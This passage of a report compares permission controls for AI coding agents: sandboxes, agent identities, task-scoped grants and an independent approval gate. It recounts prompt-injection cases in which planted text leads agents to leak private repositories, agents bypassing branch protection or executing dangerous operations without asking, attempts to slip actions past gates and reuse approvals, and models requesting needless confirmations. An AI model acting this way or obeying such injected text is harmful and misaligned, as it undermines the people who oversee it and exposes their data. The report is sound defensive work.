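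The shop has to turn it on, though, because Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default. Three further behaviours weaken it unless somebody changes the settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false
  }
}
```

If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. The second setting makes Claude Code exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. The third setting makes Claude Code ignore these requests. If the shop puts that setting in its managed file, the repository's own files can't loosen the sandbox either.

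The fourth setting involves a trade-off between oversight and interruptions. Normally Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, even in Manual mode, because the sandbox limits the damage. Fewer prompts mean less consent fatigue, which is much of the sandbox's appeal. But the whole project folder is writable inside the sandbox, so a command could change `shared/money.py` without a prompt, although the same change through the editing tool would need a person's approval. Switching automatic approval off restores the prompt for commands that no allow rule covers, but causes more interruptions. The test run would still go through because the shop has an allow rule for it. If the shop is confident in its merge gate, it might reasonably leave automatic approval on.

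The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file tools follow the permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient by itself for unattended runs. A container or virtual machine around the whole of Claude Code puts all of these behind one boundary. Even then, the network filter allows or blocks connections by domain name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can leave a way to send data out.

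### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

Three controls are mandatory in the view of NVIDIA's red team, which chose them from its experience of attacks:

| Control | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | An attacker could steal data or take remote control of the machine |
| Block file writes outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working in | Start-up files and programs elsewhere can run later, outside the sandbox |
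| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Hooks, skills and MCP settings can contain commands that run outside the sandbox |

The last control, on configuration files, is the strictest. NVIDIA accepts case-by-case user approval for writes to most other files outside the workspace, but it wants no approval option for configuration files, which only a person may change by editing them directly. The bottom row of the shop's role table has the same effect. The danger also extends beyond one machine, because a malicious hook committed to a repository can affect everybody who clones it.

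NVIDIA's other recommendations include blocking reads outside the workspace, running the whole code editor inside the sandbox, and using a virtual machine so that a flaw in the sandbox's operating system doesn't expose the main one. NVIDIA also recommends requiring fresh approval each time an action would break the isolation, instead of letting the tool reuse an earlier one. Claude Code was less strict about network access in the May documentation, where approving a new domain also allowed later connections to it.

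Together these controls produce four tiers. The first is a company-wide list of forbidden files, which no user can override. The second lets the agent read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions, such as reading one key that a tool needs. The fourth requires a person's approval for everything else.

The second tier includes `payments/`. NVIDIA's guidance covers an attacker taking over the machine and explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated agent output. An agent that follows all three mandatory controls can still write code that charges every customer twice, so the shop also needs its path rules and code owner review.

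### Codex: a sandbox first, then approvals

*Agent approvals & security* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes two separate settings that control a local session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sandbox mode determines what commands can access, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask for approval.

Codex's main sandbox modes are `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox. Its approval policies range from `untrusted`, where Codex asks before anything except known safe reads, through `on-request` to `never`. The two settings are independent, so combining `read-only` with `never` lets an agent inspect code unattended but not change it.

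OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for a folder under version control. Codex can then edit files and run commands in the project without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI also offers a reviewing model that can answer these requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for local commands | Off until somebody turns it on | On |
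| Network access in the sandbox | Approved domains, with a prompt for new ones | Off, with a prompt when a command needs it |
| Edits inside the project | A prompt in Manual mode | No prompt in the recommended setting |
| Conflict between path rules | Any matching deny rule wins | The more specific path wins |
| Control by the organisation | Managed settings | Managed requirements |

With its recommended settings, Codex would write both the refund code and the migration without asking, and would stop only when it needed something outside the project or on the network. Claude Code in Manual mode would ask about each edit until somebody wrote permission rules. Codex's defaults protect the rest of the machine better against an attacker, but Claude Code's Manual mode gives a person more chances to notice a bad change to the shop's code.

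The shop can tell Codex's sandbox about high-risk folders through a permission profile, a feature still in beta in July 2026 according to OpenAI's *Permissions*:

```toml
default_permissions = "feature-agent"

[permissions.feature-agent]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.feature-agent.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"db/migrations" = "read"
".github" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

A profile is a named set of permissions, so it is fairly close to a role. Administrators can list the profiles that users may select, and Codex then rejects all others. But if the list includes both a feature profile and an infrastructure profile, a user can pick either, which is the same problem RBAC has with role activation.

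In a Codex profile, a narrow permission can allow access to part of a folder that a broader rule denies, so a policy copied from Claude Code may allow more in Codex. Codex ignores the profile if any loaded configuration file still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, unless the organisation's managed list of profiles is in force.

In `workspace-write` mode, Codex also makes its own configuration folder and the project's `.git` folder read-only. Protecting `.git` would probably have helped the user who lost unsaved refactoring to `git reset`, because that command has to update files there. But the agent could still overwrite unsaved work through an ordinary edit, which the sandbox permits. OpenAI recommends committing often and starting each agent task with no uncommitted changes.

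OpenAI's configuration for its own staff permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes. It also includes a managed network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### Defects in permission code

Permission rules can fail if the program that applies them has bugs. The September 2026 study *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, by independent researcher Kwon Sungjin, examined five files from open-source agent projects. Only three contain permission code: a table of permitted commands in OpenCode, the part of Hermes Agent that passes approval requests to a person, and a component of Goose that uses a model to identify read-only tool calls.

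A model reviewed all five files and reported 49 defects, although the paper's four categories add up to only 41. In Hermes Agent, the code passed on a single-session approval under the label "allow always". Another part of the same file treated every internal error as a refusal, which is safe but hides the fault. Goose had no fixed rule to back up the model's judgement that a call was read-only.

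Kwon then pooled these findings with those from a simpler review prompt, removed the severity grades and had other model sessions grade the findings again. None of the roughly 75 distinct findings kept the top grade, and the graders rejected eight as false. Models from two other families also gave no top grades. The session approval in Hermes Agent was rated a minor issue. A quality-assurance engineer who read the files independently found three problems in the permission code: a hard-coded list of 138 entries without tests, the error handling and a deeply nested function. These problems make future mistakes more likely, but none is a proven way to bypass a rule.

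When Kwon repeated the study's main comparison, between a structured review method and a plain prompt, the original result did not recur. The study is small, was done by one person, and gives no rate of serious defects in permission code. Its best-supported finding is that common scanning tools detect few problems of this kind. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, reported nothing in the four files of program code. Of the issues the engineer had found, Ruff, a Python checker, flagged only the broad error handling.

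Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could switch the unsandboxed retry back on even if a developer had disabled it in her personal settings, according to Anthropic's version history. Before version 2.1.228, a `Read` deny rule did not cover the `Write` tool. A team with an older version could have had the right rule in its file but less protection than it expected.

The shop can test for such gaps by keeping a short list of requests with known answers, including the three for the refund feature, and running them after each update. In Claude Code, the test has to go through the agent, because commands that a developer types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The `codex sandbox` command runs a chosen command under Codex's sandbox restrictions, so the shop can check the sandbox without relying on the model to make the right request.

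## The agent's own identity: fixed roles or permissions for each task

A permission rule works only if it matches the harmful request, and an agent that can write programs can produce requests that no rule anticipated. Limiting the authority an agent holds avoids this problem. If the shop's documentation agent has no password for the database, it cannot change the database, whatever commands it runs or instructions it reads on a hostile web page. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) applies the same argument to agents that try to evade oversight, since they cannot misuse a credential they never receive, however well they reason.

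The argument holds only for authority that the agent cannot actually reach. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find orphaned credentials that give it more authority. The shop therefore has to count every password in a configuration file and every token that an MCP server holds as part of the agent's authority, along with the entries in its role table.

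### Borrowed accounts and separate ones

According to NIST, sharing a user's credentials with an agent has quickly become a common way to give it access to data and services. NIST instead wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

| | Developer's account | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Everything she can | What its role allows |
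| Typical credential | Her saved login or a long-lived key | A token that expires soon after issue |
| Stopping the agent | Revoking the login locks her out too | An administrator disables the agent alone |

A separate account helps much less if its credential is a permanent key. An API key, a string that a program sends to a service to gain access, works for anyone who has a copy. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, Markdown files and logs, as NIST points out, and coding agents routinely read these kinds of files.

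Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked copy can be used. When a task starts, the agent requests a token from an issuer, a trusted service that verifies the agent's identity. The token specifies the service it is valid for, the permitted operations and an expiry time. The agent presents the token with each request, and the service refuses it after expiry. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an extension to the OAuth authorisation standard, also ties the token to a private key, so a thief would need both.

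AWS describes a similar arrangement for its cloud. Agents get temporary credentials for each session, every agent role has a cap on its permissions, and organisation-wide policies help prevent agents from taking on human roles. For a high-privilege operation, an agent gets extra access when it needs it and loses it automatically afterwards.

On GitHub, an agent's access depends heavily on the type of token it uses. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the user connects it through GitHub's MCP server with a classic personal access token that carries the broad `repo` permission, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. A GitHub App, a registered program with its own identity,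 can instead obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

These tokens are more useful to a company with many repositories than to the shop, which keeps everything in one. A token that can write to the shop's repository can write to both `docs/` and `db/migrations/`, so the shop still needs its push rule or local permission rules to restrict access by folder. The agent's account makes the push rule more useful, though, because GitHub can exempt the infrastructure agent without exempting the developer who started it.

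### The overlap of person, role and task

Delegation means that a person, or another agent, gives an agent part of its authority. A safe delegation cannot create authority that the person lacks, and it should not remove the limits in the agent's role. If each source of authority is a set of permissions, as in the formal RBAC model, the agent may do only what appears in all three:

$$
\text{Allowed} = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{role}} \cap G_{\text{task}}
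$$

Here $P_{\text{person}}$ contains the permissions of the person who asked, $P_{\text{role}}$ those of the agent's role and $G_{\text{task}}$ those granted for the current task.

Suppose a developer on the payments team may propose changes in `docs/`, `payments/` and `db/migrations/`. She assigns the refund feature to the feature agent with a four-hour grant to read the repository and propose changes in `payments/` and `db/migrations/`. A contractor, who may propose changes only in `docs/`, then starts the same task with the same grant.

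| Request by the feature agent | Person | Role | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the developer: propose an edit to `payments/refunds.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| For the developer: propose a migration | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| For the developer: propose an edit to `docs/refunds.md` | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| For the contractor: propose an edit to `payments/refunds.py` | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

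The contractor's row shows the main reason to include the person's permissions. Without them, anybody who could talk to the feature agent could use its access to `payments/`. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who has less.

Refusing the edit to the help page is less welcome, because a refund feature may well need a new paragraph in `docs/`. If the developer forgot to include that folder in the grant, she has to add it. But the grant also keeps the agent out of unrelated folders, and after four hours the agent can no longer change payment code at all, whereas an agent with only a fixed role would keep that permission overnight.

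A task grant can also catch some changes that look harmless because of where they are. A feature agent would probably need access to `shared/`, which contains the price-rounding function. If the shop adds that folder to the role, the agent can edit the function in every session. The refund grant doesn't cover the function, so under that grant the agent would have to ask for permission, and the developer would learn that the change affects more than refunds.

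The same overlap applies when an agent delegates to another agent. If the feature agent starts a helper to run tests, the helper's permissions should fit within the feature agent's. On a strict reading, the feature agent cannot delegate the migration to the infrastructure agent, because it has no migration permission to pass on, so the developer has to delegate the migration herself.

### Adding delegation to an existing permission system

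Most companies already have permissions for people and would rather not rewrite them for agents. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026), both researchers at Huawei, propose a layer that adds agents to an existing permission system without changing the rules for people.

They start from relationship-based access control, in which permission depends on links between people, groups and objects. If a developer belongs to the payments team and that team may edit a folder, the system finds the path from her to the folder and allows the edit. Ibrahim and Li add agents, sessions and scopes to this graph. A scope is the project or department in which an agent is working. Their layer also supports six kinds of delegation:

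| Delegation | Limit | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None: the agent acts as the person | What a borrowed account already gives |
| Scoped | Some of the person's actions or resources | Payment code only |
| Conditional | Stated circumstances | Only from the company network |
| Temporal | A time window | Until six o'clock |
| Depth-bounded | At most $K$ further handovers | $K = 0$, so the agent cannot delegate further |
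| Group | Several people must authorise it | Payments and security leads together |

Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent $a$ can perform operation $r$ on object $o$ only if some person $u$ meets three conditions:

$$
\exists\, u : \; u \text{ may do } r \text{ on } o \;\wedge\; u \leadsto^{+} a \;\wedge\; \text{Scoped}(a, o)
$$

The arrow stands for a chain of valid delegations from the person to the agent. $\text{Scoped}(a, o)$ means that the agent has an active session in the object's scope or in one that contains it. If a delegation expires or an administrator ends the session, the next check fails. The proof also shows that people keep exactly the permissions they had before.

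Ibrahim and Li argue against putting all this in a token because a token's contents stay fixed once the issuer has created it, while an agent's task and helpers change as it works. OAuth can represent a chain of agents only with several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li's graph changes as soon as somebody adds or removes a link.

In their coding example, a developer called Alice delegates a project to a planning agent until midnight. The planner gives one agent permission to read documents and another, Copilot, permission to write to the repository. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading agent may treat the instruction as genuine, but it has no permission to push. Copilot can push only under its separate delegation, which the system traces back to Alice.

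The example assumes that every action passes through the permission system. If the reading agent also had a command line and Alice's saved Git login, it could push without any check. The proof doesn't require a delegation to cover the particular operation, so if Alice can both read and write, whoever sets up the policy has to add a condition to the delegation that limits the helper to reading. The proof also accepts the permission of any person who has delegated to the agent. If the contractor and the payments developer shared one feature agent in the same project, the contractor's request could be approved because of the developer's delegation. Whoever sets up the policy could prevent this by giving each person's sessions a separate agent identity.

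Ibrahim and Li tested the layer's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They built 13 pairs of data sets, the largest with about 786,000 links with the agents added. In the larger cases, the average check took roughly twice as long as without the agents, but the median stayed below 7 milliseconds, a delay a developer would not notice. The tests did not measure how many attacks the rules would stop or how much useful work they would block.

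### Three failures and the authority behind them

At Bashi AI, agents could suspend branch protection because they worked through the technical lead's account, which had administrator rights that their coding tasks did not require. Separate accounts for the agents, with permission to write code but not to change repository settings, would have prevented this.

A separate account for the agent would have made little difference to the Codex user who lost unsaved refactoring, because the agent needed write access to the working folder to do its job. The work would have been protected if the agent had been editing a separate copy of the repository.

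Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of the case most specific to agents, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user's token had given the agent that access. Parkinson and colleagues note that a token limited to reading the one repository in question would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. A narrow token protects the user only until her work requires different access, and then she must replace or widen it.

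### Few roles or many grants

Fixed roles are easy to inspect. The shop has three agent roles, and a new security engineer can read the whole table in a minute to find out which agent may propose a migration. The roles rarely change, so the shop's list of test requests stays valid for a long time. A grant that lasts four hours is harder to review because it may have expired before anyone looks at it.

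Critics answer that a role has to cover every task an agent might receive, so it grants more access than nearly any one of them needs. The refund task needs no access to `auth/`, but the feature role includes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to limit permissions to the current task rather than attach them to a lasting agent identity. Any increase should need explicit authorisation.

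A separate role for each task would be unmanageable. The shop's table has six rows, and with only three choices for each row (no access, read, or read and propose), there are $3^6 = 729$ possible roles. Systems that aim for narrower permissions therefore add other information to the check, usually on top of roles.

| Basis of the permission | Example in the shop | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
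| Role | Feature agents may propose payment changes | The role is too wide for most tasks |
| Attributes, such as time or a file's label | Agents may edit files labelled "low risk" in working hours | Somebody labels a file wrongly |
| Relationships | The agent acts for a member of the team that owns the folder | A forgotten link leaves a path open |
| Task | The refund task may change `payments/` until this evening | The grant omits something the task needs |

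A task grant can also be more precise than a list of folders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between which tools an agent can see and which ones the current step needs. It also sets limits on what the agent passes to a tool, how much data it gets back and what a helper may inherit. For the refund task, the shop could hide the deployment tool, limit edits to `payments/` and remove customers' names from test data.

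Noyan, an independent researcher, measured how much limiting permissions by task adds to fixed roles. The data set contains 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments, and labels show which of 15 permissions each task needs. Noyan gave each permission 1 to 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with giving an agent every permission, a fixed role for each department removed 27.9% of the points, leaving about 22 on average. A text classifier that predicts the necessary permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 5.

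That is a large gain, but the 84.4% includes permissions the classifier removed by mistake. At Noyan's recommended setting, 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a company should not use a system to block work unless it kept such failures below 10%. No setting met that standard, either for the small classifier or for Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model. Haiku came closest, at 10%, but at that setting it also granted many permissions the tasks did not need.

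The classifier may also grant more than a task needs if an attacker has added text to the task description it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises a similar objection to systems that derive permissions from a written request, because the request can be ambiguous and a manipulated one may include excessive permissions. Noyan added fixed bans on dangerous combinations of permissions as a fallback. With the classifier bypassed, these bans removed only 11.5 to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments' roles and blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

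Most proposals for task grants keep roles as an outer limit, so the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Noyan's classifier can only narrow a department's role, and AWS's caps have the same purpose. The shop could narrow its agent's role without a classifier by writing a handful of templates, such as "payment feature" or "help page", and having the developer choose one when she assigns the task. Since she chooses before the agent reads anything, a malicious comment in the issue cannot widen the grant, though it could still mislead her. The templates would be short enough to inspect, and each would give the agent only part of its full role.

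Templates don't solve the problem of tasks that change halfway. When the refund request turned out to need a database column, somebody had to decide whether to give the agent more authority. Frequent requests of this kind would bring back consent fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that prompts rarely stop anything, though it doesn't show that the approvals were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

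### Authority with a price and a time limit

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent should start with little authority, borrow more when it needs it, and see what the loan costs. They call this elastic least privilege. Three limits define what the agent can hold:

- The *baseline* is what it holds all the time, at no cost.
- The *envelope* is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
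- The *ceiling* forbids dangerous combinations, whatever the agent is willing to pay.

The main limit is that a session may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. A session still counts as having touched sensitive data after it gives up access, because the data may remain in the model's context. Starting a helper does not reset the session's count of these three elements either.

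Every loan above the baseline has a cost per minute, which the issuer takes from a budget that refills over time:

$$
\rho = \frac{1}{1 - \phi} \sum_{g} h_g \, w_g
$$

The sum covers each extra permission $g$ the agent holds. Each permission's weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The fraction $\phi$ measures how much of a forbidden combination the session has already assembled. Having one of the three properties multiplies the total by 1.5, and having two multiplies it by 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

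Loans also expire. In the paper's example, a read permission lasts at most 60 minutes and a write permission at most 20. The agent can return either one early to save its budget, and the issuer withdraws all loans if the budget runs out. If a request fits within the envelope and the ceiling but would exceed the budget, the owner decides.

The agent sees prices because models often choose more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time. A price gives the planning component a reason to choose the less powerful tool. Earlier researchers proposed similar budgets for employees, but worried that the extra decisions would burden them and that they might spend whatever was left before a budget period ended. An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired, but it has no built-in tendency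 to save.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with a short simulation of a coding agent. The agent's user has one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute.

In the ordinary task, the agent must fix a failing build in the public repository. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then obtains write access, which raises the rate to 14 units per minute. After six more minutes, it has pushed the fix and returns both permissions. The task uses 93 units in total. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and left the agent with write access more than three times as long.

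In the attack, a public issue contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository per minute, and the rate charged to its budget rises from 3.5 units per minute to 49.3 by the eighth. Its budget is too small for the ninth. The issuer then combines requests for 22 more repositories into one question to the owner. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight loans. The ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish code through a pull request.

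The budget therefore did not prevent the leak. The agent had already read eight private repositories and held each for 11 to 18 minutes, plenty of time to copy code. The ceiling stopped publication and would have done so without any prices. The budget did limit how much private code the agent could collect, and the combined request strongly suggested to the owner that something was wrong.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they say the simulation is not an empirical result. It did not test how a real model responds to prices. They propose an experiment that would, with separate tests for visible prices alone and for prices backed by an enforced budget. Until someone runs it, the claim that agents will economise is a hypothesis.

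The guarantees that do hold don't depend on the agent's behaviour. The issuer can enforce the ceiling and the expiry times even if the model ignores how much of its budget each permission uses. The budget also limits total extra authority multiplied by time. With a full budget and no top-ups, the example's agent can accumulate at most $600 + 5 \times 60 = 900$ units in an hour, equivalent to holding write access to five repositories throughout. In practice it would get less because of the multipliers. A single write can still do serious damage in a second, so Parkinson and colleagues want irreversible actions to require approval each time or to be forbidden.

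All of this assumes that the issuer controls every route to a resource and that somebody has labelled the routes correctly. The labels could cause trouble in the shop, where a refund request may begin with a customer's complaint, which is untrusted input. If the shop also labelled payment code as sensitive and every pull request as a change to the outside world, the ceiling would forbid the whole task. In the simulation, only writes to public repositories count as an outside channel, so the same policy would allow a pull request in the shop's private repository.

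For now, the simpler parts of the proposal are the most useful to the shop. The shop can already issue tokens that expire, give the agent a small set of baseline permissions and forbid a few combinations of access. Visible prices would add complexity, and there is no evidence yet that they help.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

The disagreement over roles and tasks is also unresolved in official guidance. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. They also asked how to handle agents that act on somebody's behalf, and listed software development and deployment as a possible use case to demonstrate in practice. The planned project covers agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

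The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the abstract of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk scheduled for 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has released a summary of the responses, and its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, invites further comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to both people and agents.

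On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and should be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They allow a lasting identity with short-lived permissions, so they don't force a choice between the two camps.

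The principles are not yet detailed enough for the shop to follow setting by setting. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles. NIST's cybersecurity centre plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with example configurations.

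## An independent gate: separating who proposes, approves and carries out a change

An agent with a narrow role and a short-lived token can still misuse the permissions it has. Suppose the shop lets its feature agent write one-off scripts that run against the live payment system. With the same token, a script could refund 200 customers or 2,000. An independent gate checks each action just before it happens. The agent proposes the action, the gate approves or refuses it, and another program carries it out if it is approved.

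*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues that a language model should not make access decisions. A language model generates plausible text, whereas an access decision has to be authoritative and consistent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, includes this requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable controls. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, cites it as control C9.5.3 of version 1.0, which says that application logic or a policy engine must enforce access decisions, never the model.

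Jing points out that an action can be dangerous even if every input was trustworthy. An agent with a legitimate goal might delete a protected file or reuse an old approval. Many defences against prompt injection would miss this because they inspect the text that goes into the model. A gate checks the action itself, regardless of what the agent read or how it justifies the request.

### Models told to seek approval

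Telling a model to seek approval before it does anything dangerous was unreliable in Jing's tests, though it is easier than building an independent gate. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and had each model decide 150 test cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden action. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable.

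Jing's scoring makes the models look worse than they would with a person present. The headline results count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that followed the instruction perfectly and asked every time would therefore score as permitting 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it asked for approval in only 32.7% of its calls and chose to execute in the other 67.3%. Only 30 of the 150 cases were ordinary work, so it must have let many harmful actions through without asking anyone.

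The other two models often requested unnecessary human confirmation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for ordinary work in 62.7% of calls, and Claude Opus 5 did in 28.0%. Requests this frequent would soon cause consent fatigue.

### Jing's four roles

Jing's alternative puts four roles between the agent and the operating system. The division resembles the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted policy, a second reviewed it and a third carried it out.

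| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Planner | Drafts an action and submits it |
| Policy gate | Allows the action, refuses it or asks a person |
| Executor | Checks the approval again, then carries out the action |
| Auditor | Reads the audit log on a schedule and reports unresolved entries |

Suppose the shop has sold a faulty kettle to 200 customers and wants to refund them all. The feature agent writes a script, `refund_batch.py`, and asks to run it. In Jing's system an agent can submit either a raw shell command or a typed request, which consists of an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and arguments of known types. For the refunds, a typed request might look like this (the field names are only an illustration):

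```json
{
  "operation": "run_script",
  "path": "/work/shop/scripts/refund_batch.py",
  "arguments": { "reason": "kettle recall" }
}
```

With a typed request, the gate compares a few fields with its policy and doesn't have to recognise every way of writing the same shell command.

If the shop's policy requires a maintainer's approval for any script that touches live payments, the gate sends the request to a maintainer and refuses it if nobody answers in time. Once the maintainer approves, the executor checks the approval and runs the script, and the system logs each step. Under the same policy, the gate gives the same request the same verdict, whichever model wrote it.

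Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker, or that somebody has taken control of it through prompt injection. It therefore keeps the gate, its policy and the log where the agent cannot write. The whole system is 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, small enough for a security engineer to read in full.

### The experiment

Jing wrote 313 test cases and fixed them before testing any version of the system:

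| Kind of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work the agent should be able to do | 54 |
| Openly dangerous actions, such as deleting protected files | 74 |
| Disguised attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate | 122 |
| Tampering with an approval or with the approved file | 31 |
| Faults in the system itself, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

Jing tested eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no gate to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox. The main comparison covers the disguised attempts. Jing excluded five of these because they could not have run on any system, so the percentages below refer to the other 117, not to all 313 cases.

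| Variant | Disguised attempts that got through | Ordinary work refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% (115) | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% (51) | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% (36) | 0% |
| The same, with a check of the file's contents before it runs | 30.8% (36) | 0% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% (9) | 11.1% |

The last two rows differ only in the sandbox, which stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that the gate had let through. The four roles therefore don't account for the whole fall from 98.3% to 7.7%, as Jing also stresses. A team that builds the gate without the sandbox should expect a rate closer to 30.8%.

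A variant that accepted only typed requests let through 22.2% of the disguised attempts that applied to it, but there were only 18 of these, too few to show how much typed requests help.

The results on openly dangerous actions were less impressive. In Jing's tests, the rate of wrongly permitted actions fell from 100% without a gate to 23.0% in the final variant, which would be 17 of the 74 cases. Here too, Jing counts a request for approval as permission, so a person might have stopped some of these actions. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it failed safely 87.5% of the time.

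For the final variant, Jing used a model of the sandbox's behaviour to predict the results instead of running every case inside the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attempts against the real sandbox, on a copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had a real effect. The model had predicted 7.7%, but the agreement looks like luck because none of the five was among the attempts it had predicted would succeed. Three of the five deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits changes. One deleted a file outside it, which was a real escape, and the last was unclear because of leftover test files.

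Jing repeated the real test with the sandbox and its approval step switched off. Of the 88 attempts that could be compared, 45 went from blocked to carried out and none went the other way. This result is better evidence for the sandbox than the modelled figure. In a first try, two of the attacks reached the live deployment and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored, so such tests need to run on a copy of the system.

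Six of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%) failed. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The model had predicted 11 refusals, but 5 of those were harmless reads that it had misclassified as writes. The gate allowed all six failed tasks, but the sandbox blocked them because the gate's list of permitted folders was wider than the sandbox's. A team could probably avoid many of these failures by generating both lists from one file.

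Jing, an independent researcher, built both the system and the test. The paper is a preprint that Jing has submitted to the IEEE, an engineering society. The test cases stayed fixed, but Jing repaired the system when they exposed defects, and the main results come from its fourth version. Attacks that Jing did not think of might do better against it. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, so a Linux machine like the shop's could give different results.

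The benchmark also covers dangerous operations rather than bad code. Like a sandbox, this kind of gate lets through a permitted edit even if it contains a bug that charges every customer twice.

### What an approval has to cover

The benchmark exposed two defects in how the system handled approvals. The kettle refunds show why both matter.

The maintainer reads a script that refunds 200 customers and approves it. Before it runs, the agent changes the file, perhaps because of an injected instruction, and the script now refunds 2,000. The typed request still has the same operation, path and arguments. Jing's first version checked only that the request matched the approval, so it would have run the new script. Two of seven tests that changed a file after approval deleted a decoy file that Jing had planted.

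To fix this, Jing tied the approval to a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents that changes if any byte of the file changes. The gate records the digest at approval, and the executor calculates it again just before the script runs. None of the seven tests got through after the fix. Across the 31 tampering cases, adding the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

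The digest does not prevent a second problem. If the agent runs the unchanged script twice, the digest matches both times and 200 customers get two refunds. Jing's third version allowed this kind of reuse and blocked only 77.8% of attempts. Jing then made each approval valid for one run, which raised the figure to 100%. With $H$ for the digest, the executor's rule is:

$$
\text{run the script} \iff H(\text{file now}) = H(\text{file at approval}) \;\wedge\; \text{nobody has used the approval}
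$$

The executor records the use itself. If a separate program did so and failed, the approval would stay valid without anybody noticing.

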